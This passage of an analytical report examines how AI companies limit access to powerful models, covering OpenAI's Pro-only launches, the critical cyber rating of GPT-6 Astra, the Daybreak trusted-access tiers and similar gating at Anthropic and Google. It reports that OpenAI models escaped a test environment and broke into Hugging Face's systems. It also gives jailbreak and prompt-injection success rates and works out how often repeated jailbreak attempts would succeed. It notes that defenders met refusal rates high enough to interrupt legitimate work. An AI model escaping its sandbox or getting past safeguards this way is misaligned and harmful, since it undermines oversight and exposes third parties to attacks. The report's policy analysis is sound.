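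OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying this on launch day, and it gave no example in the remarks that Forlini quotes. Greater reliability could mean, for example, that dots finish more of their tasks or that they stay within their instructions more often, and only the second improvement would answer the questions left by the September tests. A newer model could also have made dots more reliable without any help from subscribers. Still, two months of heavy use plausibly revealed many faults, and this is a clearer statement than OpenAI made about deep research.

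In November, Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, told Fortune that bringing dots to a mass audience would need a breakthrough in efficiency. In December, OpenAI said it had made one. On the more demanding tasks in LifeVal, OpenAI's new test of everyday jobs such as ordering groceries and booking classes, GPT-6.2 Sol cost about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra. Samir Ahmed, who led the work on dots, said such progress let OpenAI offer them on cheaper plans.

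When Ortiz asked Altman at the start why dots were only on Pro, he said that they needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. By December, the company could claim progress on both, but it had published a measure of only one.

### Whether Pro use ever delayed a wider release

OpenAI did not publicly say in any of the three cases that it had kept a product on Pro longer because of a fault subscribers had found. Deep research reached Plus about a week earlier than OpenAI had forecast. Dots had to wait for cheaper models, and in Europe for regulators.

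Operator is the most likely exception. OpenAI planned to extend it to Plus, Team and Enterprise but never did in almost six months, although it brought deep research to Plus in 23 days. Perhaps the agent made too many mistakes, or too many people asked it for things it could not do. OpenAI may also have seen little sense in preparing an old product for millions of people when a better one was nearly ready. Its only explanation for the merger, that many requests suited deep research better, supports the last two possibilities more than the first.

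The public record probably understates what OpenAI learned. OpenAI could update Operator's monitor quickly after finding a new attack, and it had good reason not to publish the details, because they would have helped other attackers. Such small fixes rarely appear in release notes, so their absence is weak evidence that OpenAI made none.

A long delay is harder to overlook, and OpenAI has described one. After its long-running model misbehaved in internal use in 2026, the company published an account of the failures, the pause in access and the new safeguards. It has published no similar account of a Pro launch. Either nothing so serious happened on Pro, or OpenAI dealt with it without changing the date of wider release, or it chose not to say.

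OpenAI could provide better evidence by running the same test at the start and end of a Pro-only period, first on the version Pro subscribers receive and then on the version released more widely. The test would have to be larger than the one it used for Operator. If serious errors fell from 5 per cent of tasks to 2 per cent, a test of 100 tasks on each version could easily miss the improvement, and a test that small could also show an improvement that was only chance. OpenAI would need nearly 600 tasks on each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Pro subscribers could supply that many in a day.

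## How access is limited when the danger is judged high

In August 2026 OpenAI decided it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was capable of the most serious kinds of cyberattack. It delayed the model, gave it first to organisations it had already vetted, and limited the strongest hacking abilities to users it had approved. OpenAI had released Operator first to subscribers of ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan, but it did not do the same with Astra.

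### Why OpenAI rated Astra critical

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

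In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. OpenAI had recent reason to worry, because in July it had emerged that other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*, OpenAI learned of the breach only when Hugging Face made it public.

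On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating, the company's first. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It had also gone from an ordinary account to full control of a well-protected operating system. Astra solved 86 of the security firm Irregular's 226 hardest practical challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI applied the critical rating even though Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

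Astra came out 27 days after the first announcement, and OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. No Pro-only period has led to a delay that OpenAI explained this way. But the evidence behind the Astra delay came from tests and expert assessments, before any subscriber had used the model.

### Astra's order of release

On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to "a limited set of organizations" and promised it to all Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users over the coming days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* identified those organizations as members of Daybreak Access, OpenAI's programme for vetted cybersecurity work. The announcement gave Pro subscribers no priority over Plus subscribers.

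Pro subscribers, who were used to getting new models on launch day, filled the replies to OpenAI staff's launch posts with complaints. Altman apologised for a "messy" rollout and said he hoped, but could not promise, that people would have the model by the weekend. Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that Astra began to reach Business and Pro customers on 4 September, ahead of Plus. By the next morning in China, Altman had announced access for Business, Pro and Plus in ChatGPT Work and Codex, according to 凤凰网's *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱”* (2026).

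The vetted organisations therefore had sole access to Astra for about a day, and Pro subscribers got it hours before Plus subscribers. Both intervals were too short to find and repair many faults, and OpenAI did not claim to have learned anything from them. It also offered paying users one reset of their usage allowance for each day from 4 September that they went without Astra. OpenAI would have had less reason to compensate them if it had seen the wait as a necessary precaution. The staggered release may have helped with computing load, since Astra soon strained OpenAI's capacity.

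### What paying users did not get

The more important limit was on what Astra would do for each user. Ordinary subscribers could use it to review code and fix flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from helping them write attacks. OpenAI's system card gives the share of test tasks Astra completed with and without Daybreak Blue, the defensive level of trusted access.

| Task | Astra by default | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
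|---|---|---|
| Write a small program proving that a flaw can be attacked | 2.4% | 92% |
| Carry out authorised red teaming | 7.4% | 76.9% |

No subscription raises the figures in the middle column. Subscribers to the $500 Pro plan face the same default restrictions on hacking as people who pay $20. Daybreak Blue also leaves some limits in place. On a separate test of arbitrary advanced hacking requests, Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5 per cent of them.

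At launch, OpenAI gave Astra's advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers, which included the US government according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Daybreak Blue members were to follow, but they were still waiting after late October, when OpenAI explained on its help pages that Astra kept its standard safeguards for them and that only Daybreak Red, a stricter level, unlocked more. Blue members could get fewer refusals from the weaker GPT-6 Sol and Luna. The restriction on Astra lasted for months, much longer than the Pro head start, which was over in hours.

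Safeguards on a released model are a weaker barrier than withholding it. Every subscriber uses the same Astra, which is trained to refuse hacking requests, and monitors check its answers. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets past these safeguards, could give anyone on a $20 plan access to some of its hacking abilities. In one test of difficult cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker had ten different prompts, each with an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, at least one would succeed about 59 per cent of the time.

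That calculation overstates the danger, because OpenAI ran the test without the monitors and because repeated attempts can get an account restricted or banned. Four outside red-teaming firms tried to break the model and its safeguards together, with more information than ordinary users have, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that helped with writing attacks, and OpenAI says it addressed them.

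OpenAI also treats subscribers on the same plan differently. If OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, Astra switches to a stricter setting and refuses most of the ambiguous security requests it would accept from other accounts. A flagged Pro subscriber can therefore get less help with these requests than a Plus subscriber who hasn't been flagged.

### Who qualifies for trusted access

OpenAI had been building this system since early 2026. In February it released the first model it treated as having high capability in cybersecurity, and with GPT-5.3-Codex it began a pilot that *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* calls "an identity and trust-based framework". By May the system had four levels of access, according to *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026). Everyone had the standard model. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals on defensive work, organisations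 could apply through an OpenAI representative, and only invited researchers got the most permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

OpenAI launched Daybreak that month and added the Blue and Red levels on 10 August, three days after its warning about Astra, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Blue gives defenders its general models with looser safeguards. Red provides specialised models for authorised attacks, such as when a bank hires a firm to break into the bank's network.

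An individual who wants Daybreak Blue has to meet several conditions:

- be at least 18 and in a region where OpenAI offers the programme
- have an eligible paid plan
- turn on stronger account security and register a physical security key
- pass an identity check
- have the application approved

OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the planned use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Members may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and may not build the access into products for their own customers. Organisations apply by a separate route. Red and GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, each require separate approval. GPT-6 Cyber also requires a connection from an internet address that OpenAI has listed in advance.

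The security key helps protect against the theft of a vetted user's account, which vetting alone cannot prevent. OpenAI lists compromised trusted accounts among the threats it plans for. Anthropic has had a related problem with a restricted model. According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, a group on the chat service Discord reached the model by guessing its web address, with the help of a contractor's access.

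Payment is one condition of access for individuals, but it is never enough on its own. OpenAI is willing to subsidise access, and invites charities, operators of critical infrastructure and maintainers of open-source software to apply for Daybreak access credits. It still decides who is eligible, so it can lower the price without relaxing its requirements for trust.

### Biology and government review

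OpenAI separates payment from access even more clearly in biology, where it offers GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-sciences research, to approved users. Under an academic plan that opened in October 2026, a laboratory at an American university can get up to 30 free ChatGPT seats for as long as a year, but its members still need trusted-access approval to use GPT-Rosalind. Paying $6,000 a year for the most expensive Pro plan does not give a subscriber access to the model either.

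A related programme gives vetted organisations more biological help from OpenAI's general models. OpenAI checks the institution, the intended use and who will be accountable. Other users cannot get some kinds of laboratory help that can be used for both medicine and weapons, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. Monitoring continues under the programme, and nobody gets the most dangerous kinds of help.

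OpenAI has also given early access to reviewers who judge how dangerous a model is, which few Pro subscribers have the skill or time to do. It previewed GPT-5.6 for review by the US government, and in August it said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra.

### Early access at Anthropic and Google

In August 2025 Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its model Claude click and type in a user's browser. The company limited the first stage to 1,000 subscribers to Max, its most expensive plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month. Others could join a waiting list.

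Anthropic published the attack rates that made it cautious. In 123 tests covering 29 kinds of prompt injection, attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without new safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them. In November 2025 it opened the extension to all Max subscribers and reported an attack success rate of about 1 per cent for its new model, Claude Opus 4.5. The two tests differed, so the fall does not measure the improvement exactly. Still, readers could see how vulnerable the agent was at the start of the pilot and roughly how vulnerable it was when access widened. OpenAI gave a starting figure for Operator but no comparable one when Operator's successor reached Plus.

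When Anthropic feared misuse, it chose users by who they were, as OpenAI did. It offered its Mythos models to vetted organisations, whose number had grown to 150 in more than 15 countries by June 2026. In November it released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, was open to anyone, while Claude Mythos 5.2 was available by application to organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

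Google also gave a vetted group access before subscribers to its top plan, as OpenAI did with Astra. The plan, AI Ultra, cost $249.99 a month at its American launch in May 2025 and included early access to Project Mariner, a browser agent. But Google wanted more safety evaluation of Deep Think, a reasoning mode comparable to OpenAI's pro settings, so it gave the mode to trusted testers first. Ultra subscribers got it in August.

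### What each gate can reduce

Companies often use several gates at once. OpenAI limited dots at launch by plan, age and region, and left them off for Enterprise customers until an administrator turned them on. The table rates how much each kind of gate should reduce four risks. The ratings are judgements based on how the gates work, since no company has published a measured comparison.

| Gate | Example | Misuse | Accidents | Overload | Legal exposure |
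|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | ChatGPT Pro | Weakly | Partly, through fewer users | Partly, because subscribers may be heavy users | Hardly |
| Cap on numbers | 1,000 testers of Claude for Chrome | Weakly, unless the company picks them | Strongly | Strongly | Partly |
| Region | No dots in Europe at launch | Partly, where attackers are concentrated | Partly, through fewer users | Partly | Strongly |
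| Age | Adults only for dots and Daybreak | Weakly | Strongly for children, otherwise hardly | Hardly | Strongly |
| Identity and purpose | Daybreak, GPT-Rosalind | Strongly | Weakly | Partly, if approvals are few | Partly |
| Off by default at work | Dots for Enterprise | Weakly | Strongly | Partly | Partly |

A cap on the number of users controls accidents better than a price does, because the company decides how many people have access. If each of Anthropic's 1,000 testers had faced one attack during the pilot, an 11.2 per cent success rate would have meant about 112 successful attacks. With 100,000 subscribers, there would have been 11,200.

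Identity checks can keep out a known criminal or make one easier to trace, but they don't stop an agent from deleting a verified engineer's files by mistake. For workplaces, keeping agents off by default is more useful. An administrator can test an agent on a few accounts before turning it on for 5,000 employees, and can decide which company data it may access.

OpenAI has limited access by region for legal reasons, as when it kept dots out of Europe while it waited for regulators. With Astra, it took steps to restrict access in "high-risk jurisdictions" to prevent misuse. A determined attacker may be able to disguise their location, so region limits aimed at misuse work best alongside identity checks.

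### Does OpenAI rely on price to prevent misuse?

There is strong evidence that OpenAI does not treat the price of a plan as a safeguard against the dangers it takes most seriously. For Astra and for biology, it screened people by identity and purpose, and it was ready to waive the fee for some of those it approved. Its long summary of Astra's safeguards covers refusals, monitors, bans, trusted access and the security of the model's files, but not the price of a plan. If OpenAI thought $200 kept dangerous people away, it could have let the $200 plan unlock at least some of what Daybreak unlocks.

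Deep research comes closest to a counterexample, because OpenAI listed its cost among the reasons it was poorly suited to mass propaganda. But cost was a small part of that one safety judgement, which concerned a harm that depends on volume.

OpenAI also kept Astra off the Free and Go plans, and it requires individual Daybreak members to have a paid plan. The company has not given a safety reason for either restriction. It may see some security benefit in having a customer's payment details, but high computing costs explain Astra's absence from the Free and Go plans at least as well.

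Limiting access by price may still suit unfinished products, where the main danger is accidents. Identity checks, for example, would not have stopped Operator from ordering the wrong groceries. A paid tier is also quick to open, treats all paying users alike and needs no staff to judge applications. But these are at least as good reasons for capping the number of users, and they don't justify relying on price alone for a model that could do great damage in one conversation.

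### What vetting costs

Restrictions meant to stop attackers can also hinder the defenders OpenAI most wants to help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates as AI companies tried to block attackers. Defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real before anyone will fix it, and by default Astra almost never helps with that. OpenAI conceded before the launch that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended and might interrupt legitimate work unrelated to security.

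OpenAI wants access to depend on objective criteria, so that legitimate defenders "of all sizes" can get it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The rules make access easier for a large company, which has an account manager and a security department. A 17-year-old who is good at finding flaws cannot join, and neither can an experienced researcher in a country that Daybreak does not cover. OpenAI also weighs an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity, which may favour people with an established reputation. Subsidies reduce the cost but do not remove these barriers.

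Vetting also requires more personal information than a subscription does. Individuals have to prove who they are and let OpenAI confirm the model of their security key. OpenAI keeps monitoring users after it approves them. An organisation that has asked OpenAI not to retain its data must set up a special form of safety processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber. Some security researchers have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as investigating their own government, and may prefer to forgo access.

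Mistakes are harder to fix than on an ordinary plan. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would be readmitted. Its support staff cannot overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed. Somebody who loses a security key and has to use a recovery key must wait 48 hours to get back into the account, which is a long time for a defender during an attack.
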